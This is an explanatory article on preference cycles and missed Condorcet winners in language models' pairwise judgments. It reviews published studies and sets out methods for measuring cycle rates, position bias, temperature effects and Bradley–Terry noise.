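# Preference cycles and missed Condorcet winners in language models' pairwise judgments

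## What preference cycles and Condorcet winners are

A preference cycle consists of three choices, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking can reproduce all three, because whichever option it puts first, one of the choices contradicts it. Language models, the AI systems that power chatbots, sometimes produce cycles when asked to compare options two at a time. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. It is named after Nicolas de Condorcet, who argued for pairwise majority voting in a 1785 essay, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. A model choosing for a group can miss the Condorcet winner even when its input contains every vote.

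Tests for these patterns need to distinguish a model's own judgments from those it makes for a group whose ballots it can see. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied the first kind. They asked seven models which of two jokes is funnier, which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, studied the second kind by giving three models two users' ratings of the same five options and asking for one joint recommendation. A cycle in a model's own judgments comes from the model or from how it was questioned, but a cycle in its judgments for a group can come from the ballots, with the model only reproducing it.

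### How a model gives a pairwise judgment

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. For a pairwise judgment, it contains two options, a label for each, and a question such as which is better. The model answers in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before writing each token, it computes probabilities for every token that could come next, called the token probabilities. Sampling means drawing the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce the answer A on one run and B on another. The temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token. A temperature of 0 means, in principle, always taking that token.

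A tester can therefore find out how strongly a model leans towards A by asking the question many times and counting the answers, as Chawla and colleagues did, or by reading the probabilities of the two label tokens directly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) read the probabilities in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, where five models had to pick the worse of two moral violations. Saying that a model "prefers" A means only that its answers or probabilities favour A. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model that is indifferent between two options, and has no bias towards the one listed first, should give each label a probability of one half.

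Many pairwise judgments come from a model used as a judge, which reads the answers of two other models and picks the better one. Developers rank chatbots this way because human raters are expensive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They set the temperature to 0 and ran every prompt twice to reduce the service's remaining randomness.

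### Transitivity and cycles

A cycle violates transitivity. The notation x ≽ y means that the judge finds x at least as wrong as y. Wasson and colleagues call the judgments transitive if, for any three different options x, y and z, x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. If the judgments are also complete, meaning that the judge can compare every pair (a verdict of "equal" counts), then one can assign each option x a number u(x) so that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). A cycle makes this impossible, since the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

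Their illustration is a model that selects a military target. Hitting target A forces civilians to watch soldiers die, hitting B damages an ally's tanks, and hitting C destroys a religious site. The model might call A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and give a reasonable justification each time. But it can't have been choosing the lesser wrong each time, because no ranking of the three fits all its answers. Chawla and colleagues found a real case in GPT-OSS 20B, a downloadable OpenAI model. When choosing whom a car would hit, it chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

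The absence of cycles proves much less. A model that always picked the alphabetically first option would never cycle, but its choices would be worthless as moral judgments.

A cycle makes the choice depend on which pair the user asks about first. If the user starts with A and B and compares the winner with C, C comes out on top. If the user starts with B and C, the same judgments lead to A. Xu and colleagues found a version of this in chatbot rankings that compare every chatbot with one fixed opponent, where changing the opponent changed the ranking. In the money pump, a classic argument in economics, an agent that acts on the cycle pays a little each time to trade A for C, C for B, and B for A, and ends with the option it started with and less money.

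### Condorcet's paradox

A ballot records one group member's preferences, usually as a ranking of the options and sometimes as ratings. The ballot profile is the full set of the group's ballots. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. The Borda score gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. A head-to-head majority compares two options by counting how many ballots place each above the other. The Condorcet winner is the option that beats every other option head-to-head, and a voting rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always picks that option when there is one.

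Sometimes there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates the paradox with three voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Voters 1 and 3 put A above B, voters 1 and 2 put B above C, and voters 2 and 3 put C above A, so each majority is two votes to one. First-place counts and Borda scores don't produce a winner either, because each option has one first place and a Borda score of 3. If voter 3 alone switches to the ranking A, C, B, the cycle disappears and A becomes the Condorcet winner, beating both B and C by two votes to one.

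Suppose a tester gives a model the three ballots in the table and asks, pair by pair, which option most voters prefer. A model that counts correctly will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle. A cycle is therefore not always an error, and a test on ballots has to start by working out the true majorities. If the tester instead asks for one winner, majority rule does not settle the question. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that any single fixed choice must break the cycle somewhere. If the model picks A, for example, two of the three voters can object that they prefer C.

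The voters in the paradox can be criteria instead of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters to compare language models on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects. In 51 subjects, it found three models that formed a cycle, each beating the next on most of the measures. The search tried every set of three measures out of six and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle, so 51 is the number of subjects where a cycle can be found, and a typical comparison may well have none. Still, a judge that preferred whichever model won on most measures would produce such cycles, and would give the same answers every time.

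Language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values. Chawla and colleagues suggest that each answer a model gives may come from one of several rankings, a "parliament of thoughts", with the rankings acting as voters. Even if no ranking contains a cycle, the totals over many answers could form one, just as the three voters' majorities do.

### Passing over a Condorcet winner

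When a Condorcet winner exists, a model that picks another option has departed from majority rule, but it may have read the ballots correctly and made a choice that fits a different rule. If three of five people rank blue, red, green and the other two rank red, green, blue, then blue beats each rival by three to two, but red has the higher Borda score, 7 to 6. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives this example and adds that standard methods of training models on human comparisons also amount to a Borda count.

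Models seem to settle on a rule without instructions. Du tested cases where adding up the two users' ratings favoured one option and protecting the less satisfied user favoured another. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus still committed to one option in 93% to 98% of these cases. When told which rule to use, all three applied it without a mistake. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), the recommendations of three out of four older models resembled the result of adding up members' ratings. Neither study tested majority rule directly, but their results make it unsafe to assume that a model will follow the majority.

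People have long disagreed, and still do, about whether the Condorcet winner should win. Foley and Maskin (2025), a law professor and an economist, argue that it should, because any other result overrides a majority and a contest between two serious candidates should not depend on where voters rank a third. They grant that the Borda score takes some account of how strongly people feel. The mathematician Donald Saari uses the paradox to defend Borda. He argues that three ballots forming a perfect cycle treat the options symmetrically and so should cancel out, and that the remaining voters may then clearly favour someone other than the Condorcet winner. Unless the prompt asks for the majority's choice, a missed Condorcet winner shows which rule the model's answers resemble, and calling it a mistake needs a further argument.

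### How often majorities cycle in real votes

Cycles hardly ever occur in political elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries and converted respondents' ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale into rankings. They found one election with a cycle and no Condorcet winner, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle. Their explanation is that most people judge parties by distance on a left–right scale. Few voters then rank the middle one of three parties last, and a cycle cannot arise unless some do.

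Ballots from actual elections show the same pattern as the surveys. Foley and Maskin cite 185 ranked-choice elections in the United States in which nobody had a majority of first choices. All but two had a Condorcet winner, as did all but one of 155 elections in New South Wales. One of the American exceptions was a 2022 race for school director in Oakland, California. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), Hutchinson beat Resnick, Resnick beat Manigo, and Manigo beat Hutchinson.

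Outside politics, 73.62% of the 22,309 online polls in *BallotRank* (2026) had a Condorcet winner. Ties may account for some of the rest, since even the polls with a winner averaged only 33 ballots. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a large collection of elections and other rankings. In 86% of them, one option beat all others, and in another 8%, some option lost to none but tied with at least one. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other, which can only happen if the majorities form a cycle. For rankings of cities, the same subtraction leaves 35%.

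If three voters each pick one of the six rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible profiles contain a majority cycle, or about 5.6%. The share rises with the number of options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when three or more people rank a model's answers partly at random, the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches one and the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of answers grows. A test on random ballots with many options will thus contain far more cycles than a real electorate would produce, and its results mean little unless the tester reports how many profiles had a Condorcet winner.

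### Four explanations for a model's cycles

When a model judges by its own preferences, voters' ballots cannot explain a cycle. There are four possible explanations, and the remedy depends on which is right. Asking again helps if the cycle arose by chance, but not if the model follows a rule that inherently produces cycles.

- Chance: the model has a single ranking and departs from it at random.
- Framing: the order of the two options, their labels or the wording of the question tips some of the judgments.
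- A mixture of rankings: each answer comes from one of several rankings, each free of cycles, an idea that *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies to people, animals and language models alike.
- A stable cyclic rule: the model compares options by the same method every time, and the method itself produces the cycle, as a vote among criteria can.

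## Collecting a model's pairwise judgments and counting the cycles

The four explanations predict different patterns in how often the model picks each option of each pair in each presentation order. A tester who records only one winner per pair can count cycles but can't tell afterwards what caused them. A procedure that keeps these frequencies has five steps.

1. Fix the options, the question and the wording before the first call, and leave them alone.
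2. Ask about every pair. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Ask about each pair in both orders.
4. Repeat each prompt several times, in a fresh conversation each time.
5. Store every answer in its own row, with the pair, the order, the run number, the exact model version, the settings and the raw text.

Step 3 asks about each pair in both orders to correct for position bias. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If the prompts list A–B, B–C and A–C, its answers form a perfect ranking. If they list A–B, B–C and C–A, its answers form a cycle. Neither result has anything to do with the options. With both orders, the tester can average how often the model picks A when A comes first and when A comes second, and call A the winner if the average is above one half. The model that always picks the first option then averages exactly one half on every pair, as an indifferent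 model should. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction before turning the judgments of eight small language models into rankings.

A few repeats give little evidence of a preference. Ten answers from a model with no preference split 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. More repeats cost more money, and the number of calls grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Asking about each pair ten times in each order takes 200 calls for five options and 8,700 for thirty.

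The raw text matters because models don't always answer in the expected form. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) tested models as coders of political texts. When they asked Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable model, to label the sentiment of tweets without showing it examples, it answered in full sentences 941 of 945 times. A script that searches such replies for a label can easily record a preference the model never expressed.

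### Forcing a choice or allowing ties

Most tests make the model choose one of the two options. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, told their judges to answer with exactly "A" or "B" and no explanation. Every pair then has a winner, which the counting formula below requires. But a model with no preference must still pick, so its answer depends on the options' labels, their order or chance, and these arbitrary picks sometimes form cycles.

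Allowing "equal" as an answer removes those cycles but creates two new problems. If a model rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C, it violates transitivity without forming a cycle, so the tester must count these violations separately. The cycle rate also falls as the model calls more pairs equal, reaching zero if it does so for every pair.

Wasson and colleagues did not offer a tie option. On average, their models put between 98.4% and 99.99% of the probability on the two permitted labels. Only Gemini produced words like "Both" or "Neither", and those words never got more than 0.074%. This is weak evidence that the models had real preferences, because the prompt asked for only a number. A reasonable compromise is to force the choice, treat pairs that split close to 50–50 as undecided, and report the cycle rate with and without them.

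### Sampled answers or token probabilities

Sampling works with any model, including one that reasons before it answers, but it needs many calls to give a rough estimate. Token probabilities give a precise number from one call. Wasson and colleagues labelled their options "1" and "2", so that the first token of the reply identified the chosen option, and divided each label's probability by the sum of the two probabilities.

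The main obstacle is access to token probabilities. Denney and DiGiuseppe report that OpenAI returns them for at most the five most likely tokens with GPT-6 Luna, its low-cost model, and not at all when the model reasons, and that Anthropic never returns them. Wasson and colleagues had to leave Claude out for this reason. Downloadable models don't have these limits.

Even when a model's probabilities are available, they may add little. Denney and DiGiuseppe asked models which party was further to the right in each of 347,801 pairs of European parties. For GPT-6 Luna, 74% of the probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B. Many of those pairs must have been close calls, so a probability of 0.99 from Luna can't mean what it would mean from a careful expert. A tester would find few weak preferences in Luna's probabilities, and should check that the probabilities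 match how often the model gives each answer when sampled.

### Reasoning on or off

Wasson and colleagues turned off the chain of reasoning that many current models can write out before they answer. They did this in all five of their models because they couldn't read the probability of a choice after deliberation. They leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more transitive, and note that in other research, models allowed to elaborate first have reached different conclusions.

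A model should be tested with reasoning on or off according to how people will use it. With reasoning on, the tester has to sample, and each sample should contain a fresh chain of reasoning. If the model is downloadable, the tester can compute the label probabilities at the end of a chain, but these depend on that chain, and another chain may lead to the other option. Averaging the probabilities over many chains solves this but takes about as much compute as sampling.

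### What temperature 0 hides

Testing at temperature 0 makes weak preferences look firm. Suppose a model's true rates of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are each 51%. At temperature 0, the tester sees the same cycle on every run, just as they would if the rates were 95%. At temperature 1, a cycle appears in about a quarter of single runs, roughly what coin flips would produce.

Some randomness remains even at temperature 0, which is why Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, sent every prompt three times and kept the majority answer. This randomness will mostly affect nearly tied pairs, where a tiny numerical difference tips the result. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 measures the randomness but gives almost no information about how strong the preference is. For that, a tester needs token probabilities or samples at temperature 1, where the sampled rates match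 the model's own probabilities.

### The counting formula

Once every pair has a winner, there is no need to inspect the triples one by one. Take any three options. Either they form a cycle, in which each wins once, or one of them beats the other two. An option with s wins beats both members of every pair drawn from the options it defeated, so it tops C(s,2) = s(s − 1)/2 triples. Adding this up over all options gives the number of triples without a cycle, and subtracting from the total gives the cycles:

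cycles = C(n,3) − sum of C(s,2) over all options

Here C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of sets of three. Dividing the cycles by C(n,3) gives the cycle rate.

The statisticians M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith used the number of cycles to score a judge's consistency. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest number possible, which for n options is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. A judge with no cycles scores 1, and a judge with the most possible scores 0. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) apply the coefficient to models that rank homeless households and emergency patients. They recommend it because it requires no correct answers and no assumption about how the judgments arise.

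Here is a case with five options.

| Option | Beats | Wins (s) | C(s,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 4 | 6 |
| B | C, D | 2 | 1 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | B | 1 | 0 |

There are C(5,3) = 10 triples and the last column adds up to 8, which leaves two cycles: B over C over E over B, and B over D over E over B. Five options can have at most 5 × 24/24 = 5 cycles, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The cycle rate is 2/10 = 20%.

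Option A still beats all the others, so someone who only needs the best option can take A and ignore the cycles, even though the bottom four are as cyclic as four options can be. Conversely, if thirty options contain a single cycle and it runs through the top three, the coefficient is 0.999 but no option beats all the others. A tester who has to pick one option should therefore look at where the cycles are as well as how many there are.

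Both cycles in the example depend on one judgment, E over B. If it were reversed, the ranking A, B, C, D, E would fit every judgment. In general, the number of cycles is a poor count of odd judgments, because cycles reveal those between distant options but miss mistakes between close ones. If eight options are in perfect order and the judgment between the first and last is reversed, six cycles appear. If the judgment between two neighbours is reversed instead, no cycle appears, because the result is another ranking.

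The formula needs a winner for every pair. When there are too many pairs to ask about, the tester can choose pairs at random and count cycles among the triples whose three pairs were all chosen. Pokharel and colleagues show that the share of these triples that are cycles is an unbiased estimate of the full cycle rate. But asking about 40% of the pairs leaves only about 6% of the triples, or some 260 out of 4,060 for thirty options.

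### What a coin-flipping judge would score

The three pairwise judgments among three options can come out in eight ways, and two of those are cycles, one in each direction. A judge that flips a fair coin for every pair will therefore have an average cycle rate of 25%, however many options there are. Judgments with a 25% rate are no more orderly than noise, and a rate of 10% is 40% of that level.

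The coefficient of consistency has no such fixed baseline. For a coin-flipping judge, its average is 3/(n + 1) when n is odd and 3/(n + 2) when n is even, or 0.5 for five options, 0.3 for eight and 0.09 for thirty. With five options, a coin-flipping judge scores at least 0.6, the value in the example above, 47% of the time. Pokharel and colleagues derive that with many options the coefficient gets close to 1 minus four times the cycle rate, so the two measures then carry the same information. For small sets the cycle rate is easier to interpret, and anyone who reports a coefficient should put the coin-flip value next to it.

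### Cycles in judgments of summaries

Gupta and Kumar counted cycles this way on SummEval, a collection of news articles with machine-written summaries and human ratings. They took 30 articles with eight summaries each and asked four judges which summary in each pair was better on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, one criterion at a time. Each judge answered each question three times. They made 40,320 calls, exactly enough to show each pair in one order, so the study can't separate position bias from preference.

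The cycle rate was between 0.8% and 4.1% for every combination of judge and criterion. The table shows the results for coherence. Its last two columns give Kendall's τ, which measures how closely the judge's ranking of the eight summarising systems matches the human ranking (1 means identical, 0 means no relation).

| Judge | Cycle rate | Articles with a cycle | Highest rate for one article | τ, ranking by win rate | τ, after repairing cycles |
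|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Gupta and Kumar stress that the overall rates in the first column of figures are tiny, while the second column shows at least one cycle in a third to a half of the articles (two thirds for Llama on fluency). This contrast is partly arithmetic. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so a rate of 0.8% is about one cycle for every two articles, and cycles scattered at random would touch roughly a third of the articles, as Llama's do. Mistral-Small's 4.1% comes to more than two cycles per article, yet half of the articles had none and one had 17. An average can hide an article like that one, on which the judge produced more cycles than coin flips would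 on average. Gupta and Kumar attribute most of the cycles to articles whose summaries differ only subtly, and advise testers to report the spread across articles as well as the mean.

They also tried to repair the cycles by reversing as few judgments as possible. This had little effect, as the last column shows, because there were so few cycles to remove. Eight systems make 28 pairs, so a change of 0.071 in τ means that one pair changed places. The repair moved Llama one pair closer to the human ranking and GPT-4o-mini one pair further away, and it left the other two where they were. Mistral-Small's ranking was almost unrelated to the human one both before and after the repair.

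### Why rates from different tests can't be compared

The published rates for other tasks look higher. Jahan and colleagues had three judges pick the better of two long answers to questions from sources such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, and found transitivity violations of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The rates for long answers and for summaries have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't show that long answers are harder to judge consistently, though that may be true.

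Gupta and Kumar divide the number of cycles by the number of all triples. Jahan and colleagues leave out triples that they regard as untestable, such as one in which the model picks B over A and then B over C, so that the third judgment can't produce a cycle. Such triples always have a consistent ranking, so leaving them out raises the rate. A judge that flips coins would have a cycle rate of one third under this rule, or one half if the rule also drops triples in which B loses twice. If B is equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst of the three, Gemini's 15.3% corresponds to about 11% of all triples under the first version of the rule and about 6% under the second.

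Studies can also differ in the measure they use. In an early study, *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models compare the four answer options of 1,140 MMLU exam questions at temperature 0. The transitivity scores ran from 89.1 for GPT-4o to 96.9 for Qwen-1.5-110B. The score is computed from chains of judgments that lead from one option to another, and subtracting it from 100 does not give the cycle rate. Random answers scored 59.4, whereas they would score 75 if the score were the share of triples without a cycle. Zhao and colleagues also scored the two presentation orders separately, because the models often changed their answer when the options swapped places.

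The way a study combines the two presentation orders can produce impossible cycle rates. Qian and colleagues report an average cycle rate of 0.44 for judgments of how engaging six chatbot replies are. With one winner per pair, six options can form at most 8 cycles among their 20 triples, a rate of 0.40. They probably counted cycles before averaging the two orders. A judge that favours the first position would then pick A over B in one order and B over A in the other, so the same three options could count as a cycle in both directions. If so, much of the 0.44 comes from position bias.

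The number of answers per pair also has a large effect on the cycle rate. If a model has a consistent ranking but picks the higher-ranked option only 70% of the time on every pair, 21% of triples will form cycles when the tester collects one answer per pair. For the same model, the rate falls to 17% when the tester takes the majority of three answers and to 9% with the majority of nine.

*Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested four small downloadable models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) as film recommenders, using MovieLens-100K, a public set of film ratings. The models violated transitivity in 5% to 13% of cases. Cycles can arise more easily among films that a person might like about equally than among exam options with one correct answer. Smaller models may also be less consistent, and comparing these studies can't separate the two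 effects.

Upadhyay's other results matter more to anyone who plans to show a model a whole list. In 30% to 59% of cases, the models' preference between two films changed when the other films on offer changed. In 37% to 65% of cases, a film the models chose from a longer list was not their choice from a shorter list that contained it. A low cycle rate on pairs is therefore not evidence that a model will choose consistently from three or more options.

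Pooling can make a model look more consistent than it is. Wasson and colleagues had 60 sets of judgments, 12 per model, covering different groups of moral violations and both presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the judgments fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that the model followed it at least half the time on every pair. When they averaged each model's 12 sets first, four of the five models met this standard, but three of those four did so with a ranking that matched none of the model's separate sets. This is the strongest reason to store every answer separately, since a tester can pool separate answers later but can't recover them from an average.

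Comparisons within one study design are much safer. Jahan and colleagues gave three judges the same kind of questions under the same rules, so the gap between GPT-4o's violation rate of 4.7% and Gemini-2.5's 15.3% probably reflects a real difference between the models, even though neither rate carries over to another test. The two were almost equally good at predicting which answer people preferred, with GPT-4o agreeing with the human choice 69.4% of the time and Gemini-2.5 68.3%.

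## Checking whether chance explains the cycles

Chance is the easiest of the four explanations to test. If a language model has a single ranking and departs from it only at random, most often when two options are close, its cycles should disappear when the tester repeats the questions.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave this idea its usual form in 1952. Every option has a positive score w, and the judge picks A over B with probability

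p(AB) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

If A has a score of 7 and B a score of 3, the judge picks A 70% of the time. Only the ratio matters, so doubling every score changes nothing. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) also assumes that the answers are independent once the scores are fixed. Many people use the natural logarithm of the score instead, because the gap between two log-scores then determines how often the judge picks the higher-scored item. A gap of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73%, and 3 means 95%.

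The formula can fit any rate for a single pair, and any two rates for A–B and B–C. It constrains the rates only when the third pair, A–C, is included. Because each option keeps the same score in every comparison, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. A model that follows a cyclic rule can't satisfy this.

### How often chance produces a cycle

If the three answers are independent, the chance of a cycle is the sum of two products, one for each direction:

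P(cycle) = p(AB) p(BC) (1 − p(AC)) + (1 − p(AB)) (1 − p(BC)) p(AC)

Suppose a judge has a single ranking but, because of noise, picks A over B and B over C only 70% of the time each. Those are odds of 7 to 3, so the odds of A over C are 49 to 9, or about 84%. Putting the three rates into the formula gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845, or about 0.15. Noise alone therefore produces a cycle in about one run in seven.

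If the tester asks about each pair five times and keeps the majority answer, an option with a 70% chance of being chosen each time wins the majority 84% of the time, and one with an 84% chance wins it 97% of the time. The chance of a cycle drops to about 5%.

The second case is a judge with a stable cycle. It picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. Single answers form a cycle in 0.343 + 0.027 = 37% of runs. With the majority of five answers, each of the three preferences appears 84% of the time, and the chance of a cycle rises to 59%.

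| Answers per pair | Single ranking with noise | Stable cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 37% |
| 3 | 8% | 49% |
| 5 | 5% | 59% |
| 15 | 0.3% | 86% |

Repetition therefore removes cycles that come from noise and strengthens stable ones.

Under Bradley–Terry, a triple judged once per pair cycles at most 25% of the time. The top option beats the bottom one at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the bottom one. The chance of a cycle is therefore at most p(1 − p), where p is the larger of the top-over-middle and middle-over-bottom rates, and p(1 − p) never exceeds 25%. If the more likely answers to the three pairs form a cycle, the chance is at least 25%. So a triple that cycles in half of all runs cycles too often to be explained by a single ranking with Bradley–Terry noise.

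The other difference is direction. Under Bradley–Terry, both directions of a cycle are equally likely, because each product has the same three scores on top and the same three sums underneath. In the noise example, each direction has a chance of 7.6%. In the stable example, one direction has a chance of 34% and the other 3%. A tester who runs the whole set of pairs many times can count the directions separately, and cycles that nearly always run the same way are a bad sign for the chance explanation. (Other models of noise may not give exactly equal shares.)

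### Running the repetition test

If a first round collects one answer per pair to find triples that cycle, the test should use only new answers for those triples. Adding four more answers per pair to the first would bias the result toward cycles, because the triples were selected for their first answers, which may have cycled by chance.

The second round needs more answers when the options are closer. For the majority to fall on the right side 95% of the time, it needs about 15 answers when the true rate is 70%, 65 when it is 60%, and 270 when it is 55%. Repetition never helps when three options are exactly equal, because the majorities of any odd number of answers cycle 25% of the time, just as single answers do. So the tester should look at the rates as well as at whether the cycle persists. If one of the three rates is still indistinguishable from 50%, the cycle is unresolved and should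 not be called stable. With 60 answers per pair, a cycle whose true rates are all 70% will have all three observed rates significantly above 50% about 80% of the time.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The rate was 2.9% for about half of the questions and 23.6% for the rest, with coding, writing and reasoning questions among the least stable.

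A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases. Three verdicts were enough to match it 90% of the time, and eleven were enough for 95%. The unstable half of the questions needed more than 50 verdicts to reach 95%. The answer pairs were deliberately close in quality, so most test sets should need fewer repeats. Two small judges from one company are also too little evidence for a general rule.

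A judge that follows a single ranking but has a 13.6% chance of contradicting it on each pair would form cycles in about 12% of triples. Gupta and Kumar's judges of news summaries formed cycles in at most 4.1% of triples, so chance could have produced all of their cycles, though the rate alone doesn't show that it did.

Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The verdict on one question still flipped half the time. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical differences in how the service runs the model, but the main experiment also shuffled which answer came first. If the runs at temperature 0 did too, a judge that always favours the first position would appear to choose at random on that question. Measuring chance alone requires a separate estimate for each order.

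Passing the repetition test rules out only chance. A mixture of rankings or a fixed quirk of the prompt can also produce three preference rates that form a cycle, and that cycle would persist however many times the comparisons were repeated.

### Ranking homeless households and emergency patients

The largest study of cycles in high-stakes rankings, by Pokharel and colleagues, tested three small downloadable models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In one task, the models judged which of two households seeking homeless services in St. Louis was more vulnerable, using questionnaires from 2021 to 2024 that covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. In the other, they decided which of two emergency-room patients a nurse should see first, using 500 visits from MIMIC-IV, a public set of anonymised records from a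 Boston hospital.

Each run covered a random 40% of the pairs, with one answer each, because asking about every pair would have taken too many queries. Rank Centrality, the method of Negahban and colleagues, then turned the answers into a ranking. It scores each option by how much time a random walk spends there, where the walk moves mostly towards options that beat the current one.

Pokharel and colleagues separately measured consistency within a run, meaning whether the judgments avoid cycles, and agreement between runs, meaning whether a second run gives the same ranking. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement. Either can be high while the other is low. A judge that shuffled the options before each run and answered according to the shuffled order would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be unrelated from run to run. If a judge instead gave the same cyclic answers every time,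 its ranking would be the same in every run.

The table gives both measures. The cycle rates are conversions from the coefficient of consistency, which is what the study reports.

| Records | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 2.1%, τ 0.923 | 3.7%, τ 0.887 | 4.0%, τ 0.925 |
| Families | 3.4%, τ 0.880 | 4.6%, τ 0.885 | 5.2%, τ 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 2.5%, τ 0.895 | 4.0%, τ 0.896 | 4.5%, τ 0.897 |

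Llama had the fewest cycles on all three and Qwen had the most, yet Qwen's two rankings agreed best with each other. Qwen's lead in agreement is clear for families but negligible for emergency patients, where the three values of τ lie within 0.003 of each other. The choice between Llama and Qwen therefore depends on whether one looks at cycles or repeatability.

Qwen's rankings are stable, but that doesn't mean its cycles are. Each young person took part in about 224 comparisons per run, and a ranking built from that many answers is stable even if the individual answers are noisy. Pokharel and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with Bradley–Terry judges: at the same level of within-run consistency, two runs agreed much more closely with 100 options (τ of about 0.79) than with 20 (about 0.55).

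Comparing triples between the two runs would be more informative. Each run drew its 40% of pairs independently, so about 0.4% of triples, or roughly 120,000 for the young people, should have all three pairs in both runs. If the same triples cycled in the same direction both times, chance would be a poor explanation.

The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which for a one-word answer turns a 55% preference at temperature 1 into one of about 88%. The remaining variation may come less from random sampling than from the order of the two cases, which the study drew at random for each comparison. Some replies named one case and argued for the other, so a second language model extracted the decisions, and its mistakes would look like noise in the judge.

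Pokharel and colleagues advise practitioners to start by comparing every pair in a small set of items. If consistency is high but two runs disagree, they recommend comparing more pairs. If consistency is low, they say no amount of additional data will fix it. They are right that comparing more pairs won't help, but asking about the same pairs again will remove cycles caused by noise. A practitioner who skips that step may reject a judge that only needed five answers per pair instead of one.

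### Does a level cycle rate rule out chance?

The study's other finding is that the cycle rate stays level as the number of people grows. Pokharel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' errors don't behave like Bradley–Terry noise, in which options far apart in the ranking are easy to tell apart. (Their printed definition of the rate has the number of pairs in the denominator. That is a slip for the number of triples, as their text and later formulas make clear, and anyone reusing the formula should correct it.)

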